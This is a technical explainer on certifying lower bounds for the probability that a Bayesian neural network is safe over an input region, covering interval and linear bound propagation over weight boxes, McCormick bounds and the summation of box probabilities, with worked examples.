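# Certifying the probability that a Bayesian neural network is safe

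## Bayesian neural networks and what it means for one to be safe

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights are random variables. Training produces a joint probability distribution over all the weights, rather than a single value for each, and every draw from this distribution is an ordinary neural network. Certifying a BNN means proving a bound on the probability that a network drawn this way behaves acceptably on a given range of inputs.

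Interest in the problem grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe BNNs as arguably more resilient to such attacks than ordinary networks because their weights are random. But this general resilience doesn't guarantee that a particular network will withstand an attack on a particular input, which is what matters when the network is used in a car or a hospital.

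### From one network to a distribution over networks

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function f. The output, f(Ax + b), is the input of the next layer. A common activation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Bollig shows how little we can infer about a network's behaviour from its structure. A network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output computes exactly the larger of its two inputs when its weights are suitable choices of 1, −1 and 0, but with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, the same structure computes a function that is not recognisable at a glance.

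Let w be the vector of all the network's weights and biases, and let f^w be the network with those parameters. In classification, the last layer outputs one score per class, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. In regression, the output is a number or a vector.

The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D|w) measures how well the network with weights w accounts for the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

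p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w),

which gives most of its probability to weights that are plausible and also fit the data. To predict the output y for a new input x, a BNN averages over the posterior:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) likens this average to the vote of an uncountably infinite ensemble of networks. The final decision is usually the class with the highest average probability or, in regression, the average output.

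### Two stand-ins for the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size, because the network is non-linear and has very many weights. Practitioners instead use an approximation, written q(w) here, and two kinds matter for certification.

Variational inference (VI) picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is the diagonal Gaussian, in which each weight has its own mean and standard deviation and is independent of all the others. Blundell and colleagues fit it by gradient descent on the quantity

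KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term penalises departure from the prior and the second rewards fit to the data. Minimising the sum is equivalent to minimising the divergence of q from the true posterior. At each step the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise, scales it by the standard deviations, shifts it by the means to obtain a weight vector, and then runs ordinary backpropagation. The cost in storage is two numbers per weight where an ordinary network has one. What certification gains from the independence is that the probability of finding every weight inside its own given interval is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities.

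Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It builds a chain of weight vectors whose long-run distribution is the exact posterior, using equations of motion from physics to move far through the weight space between samples. This produces a finite list of weight vectors and no formula for the posterior. HMC requires a lot of computation, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists sensitivity to settings among its drawbacks. The paper also reports that researchers now use HMC runs on full training sets as the reference for judging methods that need less computation, and that these approximations often differ substantially from the reference.

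This last finding limits what any certificate can establish. A certificate bounds the probability of safe behaviour under q(w), the approximation in use. That is a sensible target because a deployed system draws its weights from q, not from the exact posterior, but two approximations fitted to the same data can lead to quite different certificates.

### The input region, the safe set and P_safe

A safety question has two ingredients. The input region T is the set of inputs that the network must handle safely, most often a box with one interval per input coordinate. The safe set S contains the outputs that count as safe, and a list of linear constraints describes it:

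S = { y : C_S y + d_S ≥ 0 },

where each row of the matrix C_S, with its entry in the vector d_S, is one constraint on the output y of the last layer, before any softmax. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, then define the probabilistic safety of a BNN as

P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w ~ q of [ f^w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T ].

P_safe is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps every input in T into S. Batten and colleagues call this probabilistic robustness. A BNN is safe with probability at least η when P_safe ≥ η.

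The 2020 paper illustrates the definition with a BNN trained on 50 noisy points around the curve y = x³. The region T is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and the safe set S is the interval from −5 to 5, expressed by the constraints y + 5 ≥ 0 and 5 − y ≥ 0. The true curve stays within ±0.008 on T, so any failure comes from networks that the noisy data did not rule out. P_safe is the posterior probability of the networks that do not fail.

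The absence of adversarial examples can be written in the same form. Suppose that x₀ is an image of class c and that an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Then T is the box of all images whose pixels each lie within ε of the corresponding pixels of x₀. The network still predicts c when the score of class c is at least as high as that of every other class k, so S has one constraint y_c − y_k ≥ 0 for each k. In matrix form, the row for class k has 1 in column c, −1 in column k and zeros elsewhere, and d_S is zero. A handwritten-digit classifier with ten classes therefore needs nine rows. Constraints on the raw scores are enough because softmax preserves their order. P_safe is then the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has no adversarial example in T.

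If distance means Euclidean distance, the permitted images form a ball, and the standard approach is to enclose the ball in a box. A proof that covers the box also covers the ball. A failed proof doesn't settle whether the ball is safe, because the unsafe input may lie in a corner of the box outside the ball. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) explain this asymmetry in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They also name two other properties that pairs of this kind can capture: monotonicity, where raising a certain input never lowers the output, and individual fairness, where similar people receive similar outputs.

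Since the randomness lies entirely in the weights, P_safe has a geometric reading. Some points of the weight space give networks that map T into S, and P_safe is the posterior probability of the set of all such points. Any subset of it is a safe weight set. Batten and colleagues offer an example small enough to draw, a network with one input, two weights and no biases,

f^w(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)),

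with an independent standard Gaussian for each weight and the requirement that the output at x = 1 be at most 1. If either weight is negative or zero, the output is 0 and the network is safe. If both are positive the output is w₁w₂, so the unsafe weights fill the part of the positive quadrant above the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Numerical integration puts their probability at about 0.05, which makes P_safe about 0.95. Widening T from the single point 1 to the whole interval from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because the output of each such network is largest at x = 1. Real networks have thousands or millions of weights, and no one can draw the boundary of the safe region or integrate over it.

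HMC approximates the posterior with a finite list of networks, so P_safe is the total probability of the safe networks on that list. If the list holds 100 equally weighted networks and 86 of them are safe, P_safe is 0.86.

### Why "for all x" stands inside the probability

The definition fixes an order of events: first the draw of a network, then the test of that one network on every input in T. Reversing the order gives a different and weaker quantity. One could compute, for each input x separately, the probability that a random network is safe at x, and then take the lowest value over T. Wicker and colleagues relate the two by an inequality in their 2020 paper:

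P_safe(T, S) ≤ inf over x ∈ T of Prob[ f^w(x) ∈ S ].

A network that is safe on all of T is also safe at any given point x in T, so the probability that it is safe on all of T can never exceed the probability that it is safe at x.

The two sides can differ by 1/2. Take a BNN with a single weight w that equals 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, and let f^w(x) = wx. Let T be the interval from −1 to 1, and let an output be safe when it is at most 1/2. The network with w = 1 fails for inputs above 1/2, and the one with w = −1 fails for inputs below −1/2. No input makes both networks fail, so each input is safe with probability at least 1/2. But each network fails somewhere in T, so P_safe is 0. The gap can be even larger. If 100 equally likely networks each fail somewhere in T, and no two fail on the same input, then every input is safe with probability at least 0.99, but P_safe is still 0.

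Which quantity matters depends on what the adversary knows. If a new network is drawn for each query and the attacker must choose the input before the draw, the pointwise probability determines the attacker's chance of success. If a manufacturer draws one network, installs it and lets the attacker search T for an input where its output is unsafe, only P_safe measures the risk. A BNN has decision robustness if its final, averaged decision is safe on all of T. In the example with two networks, the BNN has this property because the average output is 0 at every input, well inside the safe set, even though neither network is safe on all of T.

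A similar objection applies to the popular use of BNNs to flag an input as suspicious when the sampled networks disagree about it. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* that these uncertainty estimates each concern a single input, and they cite evidence that attackers can craft adversarial examples with low uncertainty.

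### What makes the problem hard

All of the randomness in P_safe comes from the weights, so every input in T counts equally, however unlikely it is to occur. A neighbouring line of research, including *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), instead studies a fixed network whose input is random with a known distribution. This approach suits sensor noise but can mislead when there is an attacker, because, as Cardelli and colleagues observe, adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space. A network may be safe with probability 0.999999 over random inputs and still have an adversarial example close to every image.

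Checking every input takes a lot of computation, even for one fixed network. One such problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. If the output constraints describe unsafe outputs, showing that no such input exists proves the network safe. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Earlier work from 2017 had claimed the same result, but Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in its proofs.

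Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is known, the network is linear and the question becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But k neurons have up to 2^k combinations of states. The problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. A BNN with a Gaussian posterior raises the same problem for a continuum of weight vectors, so computing P_safe exactly is infeasible even for networks of moderate size, and researchers look for bounds instead.

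### From estimates to certified bounds

The first guarantees of this kind were statistical. In March 2019, Cardelli and colleagues considered the complementary probability, that some input in T makes the network's output differ from its output at a reference point. They estimated it by sampling networks from the posterior and verifying each one, with an error and a confidence level that the user sets in advance. That September, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* applied the approach to simulated driving, to estimate the probability that a Bayesian controller keeps the car safe over a finite period.

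In 2020, Wicker and colleagues published a lower bound on P_safe that is certain to hold, given the posterior and exact arithmetic, whereas a statistical bound can be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses. They say no earlier method gave certified guarantees for BNNs against adversarial changes to the input. They computed non-trivial bounds for networks with millions of weights in a few minutes. Their 2023 paper added certified upper bounds on P_safe, and certified bounds on the averaged decision for posteriors that extend over the whole weight space, as a Gaussian does. Berrada and colleagues had bounded averaged predictions in 2021, but only for posteriors clipped to a finite range.

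## Checking a whole box of weights at once

Under a Gaussian posterior, every individual weight vector has probability zero, so proving one sampled network safe adds nothing to a lower bound on P_safe. The proof has to cover a set of weights with nonzero volume. The usual choice is a weight box R, which gives each weight its own interval. The method of Wicker and colleagues relies on a test that, when it succeeds, proves that every network in the box maps all of T into S. The test does not use the posterior, and the probability of the box is calculated separately.

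Let c be a row of the matrix C_S and d the matching entry of d_S. The box is safe exactly when, for every row,

min over w ∈ R and x ∈ T of [ c · f^w(x) + d ] ≥ 0.

Finding this minimum is at least as hard as verifying a single network, which is the special case of a box with zero width. But the test only requires a provable lower bound on the minimum that is not negative. Bound propagation computes a lower bound by carrying bounds through the network one layer at a time.

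### Products of two unknowns

Each neuron i applies the activation function σ to its pre-activation

ζ_i = Σ_j W_ij z_j + b_i

where the z_j are the inputs of its layer.

In an ordinary network, W and b are known and only z varies, so the sum is linear in z and the activation function is the only source of difficulty. In a weight box, W_ij varies too, so every term of the sum is a product of two unknowns. These products are neither convex nor concave, and methods built for fixed weights cannot handle them. Wicker and colleagues extended two of these methods, interval bound propagation (IBP) and linear bound propagation (LBP), to cover such products. Both methods are standard for ordinary networks, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes bound propagation as a key ingredient of the leading verifiers.

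### Interval bound propagation

IBP keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound on its value. Suppose that these bounds are known for the inputs z_j of a layer. With superscripts L and U for lower and upper ends, IBP bounds each product by its values at the four corners:

t_ij^L = min { W_ij^L z_j^L, W_ij^L z_j^U, W_ij^U z_j^L, W_ij^U z_j^U },

and t_ij^U is the maximum of the same four numbers. The corners are enough because the product is linear in either factor when the other stays fixed, so moving one factor and then the other to an end of its interval always reaches an extreme. For a weight between −1 and 2 and an activation between 3 and 5, the corner products are −3, −5, 6 and 10, and the product lies between −5 and 10.

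Adding up the terms and the bias gives the bounds on the pre-activation:

ζ_i^L = Σ_j t_ij^L + b_i^L and ζ_i^U = Σ_j t_ij^U + b_i^U.

Most activation functions never decrease, so the neuron's output lies between σ(ζ_i^L) and σ(ζ_i^U). For a function that rises and falls, Wicker and colleagues (2023) split the curve into monotone pieces. They also handle convolutional layers by rewriting them as fully connected ones. After the last layer, IBP gives an interval for each output, and the weight box passes the test if the box formed by these intervals lies inside S.

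IBP gives the exact output range for the two-weight network of Batten and colleagues, ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)), because each variable occurs only once in the formula. Suppose x ranges over [0, 1], both weights range over [−1, 1], and outputs up to 1 are safe. Then w₁x lies in [−1, 1], the inner ReLU gives [0, 1], multiplying by w₂ gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU gives [0, 1]. These few steps prove that all of the infinitely many networks in the box are safe. If the weights range over [−1.1, 1.1] instead, the upper bound becomes 1.21 and the test fails. This failure is correct because the network with both weights at 1.1 outputs 1.21 at x = 1.

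Now take a network in which the input occurs twice:

y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x),

with x in [0, 1], both weights in [0.95, 1.05] and S = { y ≤ 0.1 }. The output weights are fixed at 1 and −1. Since nothing here is negative, y equals (w₁ − w₂)x and never exceeds 0.1, so every network in the box is safe. IBP bounds each product by [0, 1.05], and the ReLUs leave these intervals unchanged. Subtracting one interval from the other gives [−1.05, 1.05], and the test fails by a wide margin. An output near 1.05 would require x to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. IBP allows this impossible combination because, once it has replaced each term by an interval, nothing records that both depend on the same x.

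### Linear bound propagation

LBP bounds each neuron with two linear functions of the inputs and weights instead of two numbers. This requires one linear approximation for the activation function and another for the product of the weights and the previous layer's outputs.

For the ReLU there are three cases, which *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) sets out. If the pre-activation ζ can't be positive, the output is 0. If ζ can't be negative, the output is ζ itself, and the linear bound is exact. If ζ may have either sign, the neuron is unstable, and its output satisfies

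αζ ≤ ReLU(ζ) ≤ ζ^U (ζ − ζ^L) / (ζ^U − ζ^L),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. When ζ lies between −1 and 3, this line is 0.75ζ + 0.75, which overshoots by 0.75 at ζ = 0. Chords and tangents serve the same purpose for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

The approximation for the product comes from McCormick's inequalities, a 1976 result in optimisation. Neither W − W^L nor z − z^L can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (W − W^L)(z − z^L) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound, and the same step with W^U − W gives an upper bound:

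Wz ≥ W^L z + z^L W − W^L z^L,

Wz ≤ W^U z + z^L W − W^U z^L.

The right-hand side of both formulas is linear in the unknowns W and z, because the superscripted quantities are known numbers. The lower bound is less than the true product by exactly (W − W^L)(z − z^L), which is at most the width of the weight interval times the width of the activation interval. If the weight is fixed, this error is zero and the method reduces to the ordinary one.

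To pass through a whole network, LBP starts with the first layer and applies McCormick's inequalities to every product. This bounds each pre-activation below and above by linear functions of x and the first layer's weights. Minimising one function and maximising the other gives the interval in which the pre-activation lies, and this interval determines the two lines for the activation function. In the next layer, McCormick's lower bound contains the term W^L z, in which W^L is a known number. If W^L is positive, LBP replaces z by its lower linear function. If W^L is negative, it uses the upper one, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Repeating these steps yields, for each output, a bound of the form

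f_i^w(x) ≥ μ · x + Σ_l ν^(l) · W^(l) + λ,

where the sum runs over the layers, the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and μ, ν^(l) and λ are known numbers. Minimising this over the boxes is easy. Each variable goes to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.

In the example with y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x), the lower end of x is 0, so McCormick's inequalities reduce to

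0.95x ≤ w₁x ≤ 1.05x,

and the same holds for w₂x. Both ReLUs receive numbers that are never negative, so they change nothing. For the upper bound on y, LBP takes the upper function of the first term and the lower function of the second:

y ≤ 1.05x − 0.95x = 0.1x ≤ 0.1.

The lower bound is −0.1 by the same argument. LBP therefore returns the exact range, [−0.1, 0.1], and proves the box safe. It succeeds because x is still a variable when LBP combines the two terms, so most of it cancels.

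LBP is not always tighter than IBP. Suppose that W lies in [1, 2] and z in [−2, −1]. The largest product at the four corners is −1, but the McCormick upper bound that Wicker and colleagues use, 2z − 2W + 4, has a maximum of 0. McCormick's full set has a second inequality on each side, and the second upper bound, z − W + 1, has the correct maximum of −1. The problem can't arise after a ReLU, because z^L is then at least 0 and the two inequalities that Wicker and colleagues use have the same extremes as the four corners. A verifier with enough compute can run both methods and keep the better bound for each neuron.

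### What the two methods cost

For a network with K hidden layers whose largest weight matrix has n × m entries, Wicker and colleagues give the time complexity of one IBP pass as O(Knm), which is linear in depth. LBP takes O(K²nm) time. It has the extra factor of K because its linear functions at each layer include coefficients for the weights of all earlier layers, so each layer takes more work than the one before.

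The paper's experiments on an aircraft collision-avoidance task measured the trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bound. The BNN had one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and one of the properties required a certain advisory to stay top-ranked throughout a region of inputs. Testing 9,000 weight boxes with IBP took 117 seconds and gave a certified lower bound on P_safe of 0.970. LBP took 628 seconds and raised the bound to 0.987. This cut the probability left unproved by more than half, from 0.030 to 0.013, though the paper calls the LBP bound slightly tighter.

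Applying the four-corner rule directly means taking a minimum and a maximum for every weight, which fast matrix-multiplication routines don't do. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) points to algorithms by Rump and by Nguyen that compute or slightly over-estimate the interval product of two matrices. Each interval operation then takes at most four times as much computation as its ordinary counterpart, so testing a box with IBP takes a few times as long as running one network on one input.

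### Folding the safe set into the last layer

Both methods bound each output separately, but S usually concerns differences between outputs. Suppose a classifier's last layer computes scores y₁ = w₁z and y₂ = w₂z from one activation z in [1, 2], with w₁ in [2.0, 2.2] and w₂ in [1.0, 1.2]. The safe set requires y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0. IBP gives y₁ ≥ 2.0 and y₂ ≤ 2.4, which guarantees only y₁ − y₂ ≥ −0.4, so the box fails the check.

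Wicker and colleagues avoid this loss by stopping at the last hidden layer and merging the constraint with the final weights. If c is a row of C_S, and W and b belong to the last layer, then

c · f^w(x) + d = Σ_l ( Σ_j c_j W_jl ) z_l + Σ_j c_j b_j + d.

The expression in brackets is a single merged weight for hidden neuron l, and its interval follows from the intervals of the W_jl. In the example, the merged weight is w₁ − w₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Multiplying by z gives a lower bound of 0.8, so the box passes. The LBP version applies the row's coefficients to the linear functions of the outputs before minimising, so shared variables can cancel.

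Folding does not help IBP in the earlier example with y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x), because the shared variable is x, and IBP has already replaced x by intervals when it reaches the last layer.

### Other uses of weight boxes

The same subproblem arises in recent work outside Bayesian learning. Sosnin and colleagues compute a box that contains every weight vector training could produce if someone altered the training data within stated limits, then bound the outputs of all networks in the box. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses IBP to certify an upper bound on a network's loss that holds for every parameter vector in a box.

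Sosnin and colleagues also extend CROWN, a widely used form of LBP that works backwards from the outputs to the inputs. With fixed weights, the sign of each weight determines whether the upper or the lower line of a neuron applies. If a weight's interval contains zero, its sign is ambiguous and this rule no longer works. Their extension therefore uses intervals for the coefficients of the linear functions too. The forward scheme of Wicker and colleagues avoids this problem because McCormick's inequalities multiply each activation by an end of the weight's interval, whose sign is known.

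In Sosnin and colleagues' work, the box itself introduces error. The weights that training can reach depend on one another, so a box that encloses them also includes many combinations that training can't produce. A BNN verifier avoids this error because it can choose its boxes freely.

### Why exact solvers do not carry over directly

A mixed-integer linear program can determine exactly whether an ordinary ReLU network is safe. The program has a variable for each unstable neuron, which is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on, and everything else is a linear constraint.

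Letting the weights vary within a box removes the linearity because, as Batten and colleagues point out, multiplying one layer's unknown weights by the next layer's produces polynomial terms. With K hidden layers, the output contains products of K + 1 weights and one input coordinate. A solver that accepts quadratic constraints can treat each layer's activations as separate variables, so that no product has more than two factors. Sosnin and colleagues call such encodings the most precise of those they consider, but solving them is an NP-hard, non-convex problem.

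ReLU networks offer a way to avoid the products. If z is never negative, Wz takes exactly the values between W^L z and W^U z, and both limits are linear in z. Each weight occurs only once in a fully connected layer, so two linear inequalities per neuron describe the layer without error. Each input that can be negative needs an additional 0-or-1 variable. The solver's running time still depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons, which tends to grow with the width of the box. Lechner and colleagues applied mixed-integer programming to BNNs in 2021, but Batten and colleagues note that the approach works only for small networks.

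### Where the looseness comes from

A weight box introduces new uncertainty at every layer, whereas an ordinary verification problem has uncertainty only in the input. If neither interval contains zero, the product of a weight W ± r and an activation z ± δ has half-width |W|δ + r|z|. The pre-activation therefore has half-width

Σ_j ( |W_j| δ_j + r_j |z_j| ),

apart from the bias. The first part is uncertainty inherited from the previous layer, and the second part comes from this layer's own weights.

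Consider a fixed input with 256 coordinates, all equal to 1, and let every weight vary by ±0.001. The first layer's pre-activations then vary by ±0.256. Suppose that the resulting activations are centred at 1 and that the next layer's weights have size 0.05. That layer multiplies the existing uncertainty by 256 × 0.05 = 12.8 and adds 0.256 of its own, for a total of about ±3.5. Up to this depth the intervals are tight, because with a fixed input no variable occurs twice, so the box does contain networks whose outputs lie that far apart. In the third layer, each first-layer weight affects the output through many neurons at once. IBP ignores this dependence, so its intervals become wider than the true range.

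LBP has sources of error of its own. Consider again y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x) with the same weight box, but let x range over [−1, 1]. The output still never exceeds 0.1, since both terms are 0 when x is negative. The two neurons are now unstable, with pre-activations between −1.05 and 1.05, and the upper line for the ReLU is 0.5ζ + 0.525. If the lower line has slope α, the inequalities above give

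y ≤ |0.525 − 0.95α| + 0.575 + 0.1α.

Slopes of 0 and 1 both give 1.10, slightly worse than IBP's 1.05. The best slope, about 0.55, gives 0.63, which is much better but does not prove that y ≤ 0.1. The choice of slope also matters in ordinary verification, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a verifier can optimise it separately for the lower and upper bounds on the output.

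Splitting T at x = 0 solves the problem. On [−1, 0] both neurons are off and y is 0, while on [0, 1] LBP gives the exact bound of 0.1. Splitting an input region with one coordinate takes little work, but cutting each of a thousand weight intervals in half would create 2^1000 boxes. Wicker and colleagues mention splitting as a refinement in their 2023 paper, but warn that it would sharply increase computing time.

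These errors compound. A wider weight box widens the pre-activation intervals, which makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each of them. The resulting wider activation intervals then increase the McCormick error in the next layer. The 2023 paper shows the combined effect on handwritten digits. For a range of architectures, Wicker and colleagues computed the largest image perturbation they could certify as safe and the smallest they could certify as unsafe. The gap between the two widened as the networks became deeper or wider, which they attribute partly to the additional propagation steps and partly to the larger number of weights. Testing more boxes doesn't remove the error in each test, so the certified bounds need not converge to the true P_safe.

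### What a failed check means

Bound propagation is sound, meaning it never passes an unsafe box, but incomplete, meaning it may fail a safe one. For example, IBP rejected [0.95, 1.05] × [0.95, 1.05] although every network in that box was safe. A failure may mean that the box contains unsafe weights, that the bounds are too loose, or both. The output intervals alone don't show which, so proving that a box is unsafe takes a different test. If a method discards every box that fails, its lower bound on P_safe is still valid but may be far too small.

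The soundness claim assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double precision, 1.05 − 0.95 comes out slightly above 0.1, so a naive program would reject the box that LBP has just proved safe. Rejecting a safe box doesn't affect soundness, but rounding in the opposite direction can pass an unsafe one. A verifier can protect its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The network also rounds when it runs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that a formally verified certifier produced false certificates because it used exact arithmetic and assumed that the network did too.

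## Adding up the posterior probability of the certified boxes

Bound propagation can prove that every network whose weights lie in a given box is safe. To turn such proofs into a lower bound on P_safe, a verifier must also compute the posterior probability that the weights lie in one of the certified boxes.

### Why any certified set gives a lower bound

Let H be the maximal safe weight set, which contains every weight vector whose network maps T into S:

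H = { w : f^w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T }.

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues built their method on the identity

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H q(w) dw.

P_safe is defined as the probability that w falls in H, which equals the integral of q over H because w has density q.

Nobody can describe H for a realistic network. But q is never negative, so integrating it over only part of H can't give too large a number. Every safe weight set Ĥ therefore gives a certified bound:

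∫_Ĥ q(w) dw ≤ P_safe(T, S).

The bound treats all weights outside Ĥ as unsafe, whether they are or not. It holds however the verifier found Ĥ.

Consider again the network y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x), with x in [0, 1] and outputs up to 0.1 counted as safe. Suppose the posterior makes w₁ and w₂ independent Gaussians with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. Negative weights are more than 20 standard deviations below the mean, so we can ignore them. The largest output over T is w₁ − w₂, or 0 if that is greater, and H is the set where w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0.1. The difference w₁ − w₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05√2 ≈ 0.071, so P_safe = Φ(0.1/0.071) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

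LBP proved the box [0.95, 1.05] × [0.95, 1.05] safe. The box extends one standard deviation either side of the mean, so each weight falls inside its interval with probability 0.683, and both do with probability 0.683² ≈ 0.466. This certifies that P_safe ≥ 0.466, a lower bound about half the true value. IBP failed to prove the box safe, so the box adds nothing to the bound computed with IBP.

### The 2020 algorithm

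The algorithm of Wicker and colleagues takes the regions T and S, a diagonal Gaussian posterior with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, a number of draws N and a weight margin γ. It repeats these steps N times:

1. Draw a weight vector w′ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by giving weight j the interval from w′_j − γσ_j to w′_j + γσ_j.
3. Run IBP or LBP on the box together with T.
4. Keep the box if the resulting output range lies in S, and discard it otherwise.

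Finally, it removes overlaps between the kept boxes and adds up their probabilities. (The pseudocode scales the margin by each weight's variance, but the accompanying program uses the standard deviation.)

The algorithm draws weights at random only to choose which boxes to test, so its result is a bound rather than a statistical estimate. An unlucky run gives a smaller bound, but the bound still holds.

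Drawing the centres from q puts most boxes where the posterior probability is high. It can also reach separate pieces of H, which in general isn't connected. With a wider margin, each box holds more probability but is more likely to fail the test.

### The probability of one box

For a diagonal Gaussian, the probability of a box R with intervals [l_j, u_j] has a closed form:

P(R) = ∏_j ½ [ erf( (μ_j − l_j) / (σ_j√2) ) − erf( (μ_j − u_j) / (σ_j√2) ) ].

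Here erf is the error function, which is related to Φ by Φ(t) = ½[1 + erf(t/√2)]. Each factor equals Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j), the probability that weight j lies in its interval. For a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05, the interval from 1.00 to 1.10 gives Φ(2) − Φ(0) ≈ 0.477. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights.

### Overlapping boxes

Boxes around nearby draws can overlap, and adding their probabilities would then count the shared part more than once, which can produce a false certificate. For example, if the algorithm found the box [0.95, 1.05] × [0.95, 1.05] twice and added 0.466 each time, it would return 0.932, which exceeds the true P_safe of 0.921.

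Suppose the method also certifies the box with w₁ in [0.90, 1.00] and w₂ in [1.00, 1.10], which has posterior probability 0.477² ≈ 0.228. This box overlaps the first where w₁ is in [0.95, 1.00] and w₂ is in [1.00, 1.05], a region with probability 0.341² ≈ 0.117. Subtracting the overlap so that it is counted only once gives a total probability of 0.466 + 0.228 − 0.117 = 0.577 for the two boxes.

For M boxes, the inclusion–exclusion principle extends this correction. Let B_k be the sum of the probabilities of all intersections of k different boxes. Then

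P(H₁ ∪ … ∪ H_M) = B₁ − B₂ + B₃ − … ± B_M.

An intersection of boxes is either empty or another box, so the product formula gives every term. The difficulty is that M boxes produce 2^M − 1 terms. With 1,000 boxes, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

Bonferroni's inequalities allow the calculation to stop early. Stopping after a subtracted sum gives a lower bound on the total, and stopping after an added sum gives an upper bound, so a certificate can use B₁ − B₂. Wicker and colleagues proposed this in 2023, although the formula in their appendix has the signs reversed. The shortened sum becomes useless when many boxes overlap heavily. For example, five copies of a box with probability p have B₁ = 5p and B₂ = 10p, so the lower bound is −5p. Keeping only boxes that do not overlap is simpler and also valid.

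The 2020 algorithm instead merges overlapping boxes one dimension at a time. If this means replacing two boxes with the smallest box that contains both, the step is unsound unless the merged box passes its own safety check. In the example, the squares [0.95, 1.05]² and [1.025, 1.125]² are both safe because w₁ − w₂ never exceeds 0.1 in either. The smallest box around them is [0.95, 1.125]², which contains the network with w₁ = 1.125 and w₂ = 0.95. That network outputs 0.175 at x = 1, well above the limit.

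### Correlated weights and sampled posteriors

The product formula requires independent weights. For a Gaussian with correlated weights, Wicker and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo integration, which draws weight vectors from q and computes the fraction that land in the certified boxes. The boxes are still certified, but their total probability is an estimate, so the bound on P_safe is statistical.

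Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary correction. If a fraction p̂ of n independent draws lands in the boxes, then with confidence 1 − δ the boxes hold at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 draws and 99% confidence, the amount to subtract is about 0.015.

These draws must be independent of the ones that determined the boxes. Wicker and colleagues say that the draws used for integration can also serve as box centres, but this reuse would invalidate the guarantee. Every centre lies inside its own box, so counting centres measures how often boxes pass the safety test, not how much probability they hold. The estimate could be near 1 even if the boxes hold almost no probability.

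Šidák's inequality (1967) gives a certified lower bound, without sampling, on the probability of a single box centred on the mean. The box's probability is at least the product of its one-dimensional probabilities, however the weights are correlated.

Wicker and colleagues set the weight margin to zero for the finite list of weight vectors that HMC produces, so each box contains a single vector. The verifier then adds up the probabilities of the vectors it proves safe. Distinct vectors can't overlap, so the sum needs no correction. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, this took 0.073 seconds per bound, compared with 0.544 seconds for a Gaussian posterior.

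The resulting bound is certified for the list but not for the continuous posterior that the list approximates. To bound the probability under the continuous posterior, the 2020 paper keeps boxes of positive width and estimates their probability from samples. This makes the bound statistical again, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly because successive HMC samples depend on one another.

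### The effect of dimension

Every additional weight multiplies the probability of a box by another factor below 1. Batten and colleagues give the example of a box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean. It contains any one weight with probability 0.9973, but it contains all of 1,000 weights with probability only 0.9973^1000 ≈ 0.07. No other box of the same size has a higher probability, because an interval of fixed width contains the most Gaussian probability when centred on the mean.

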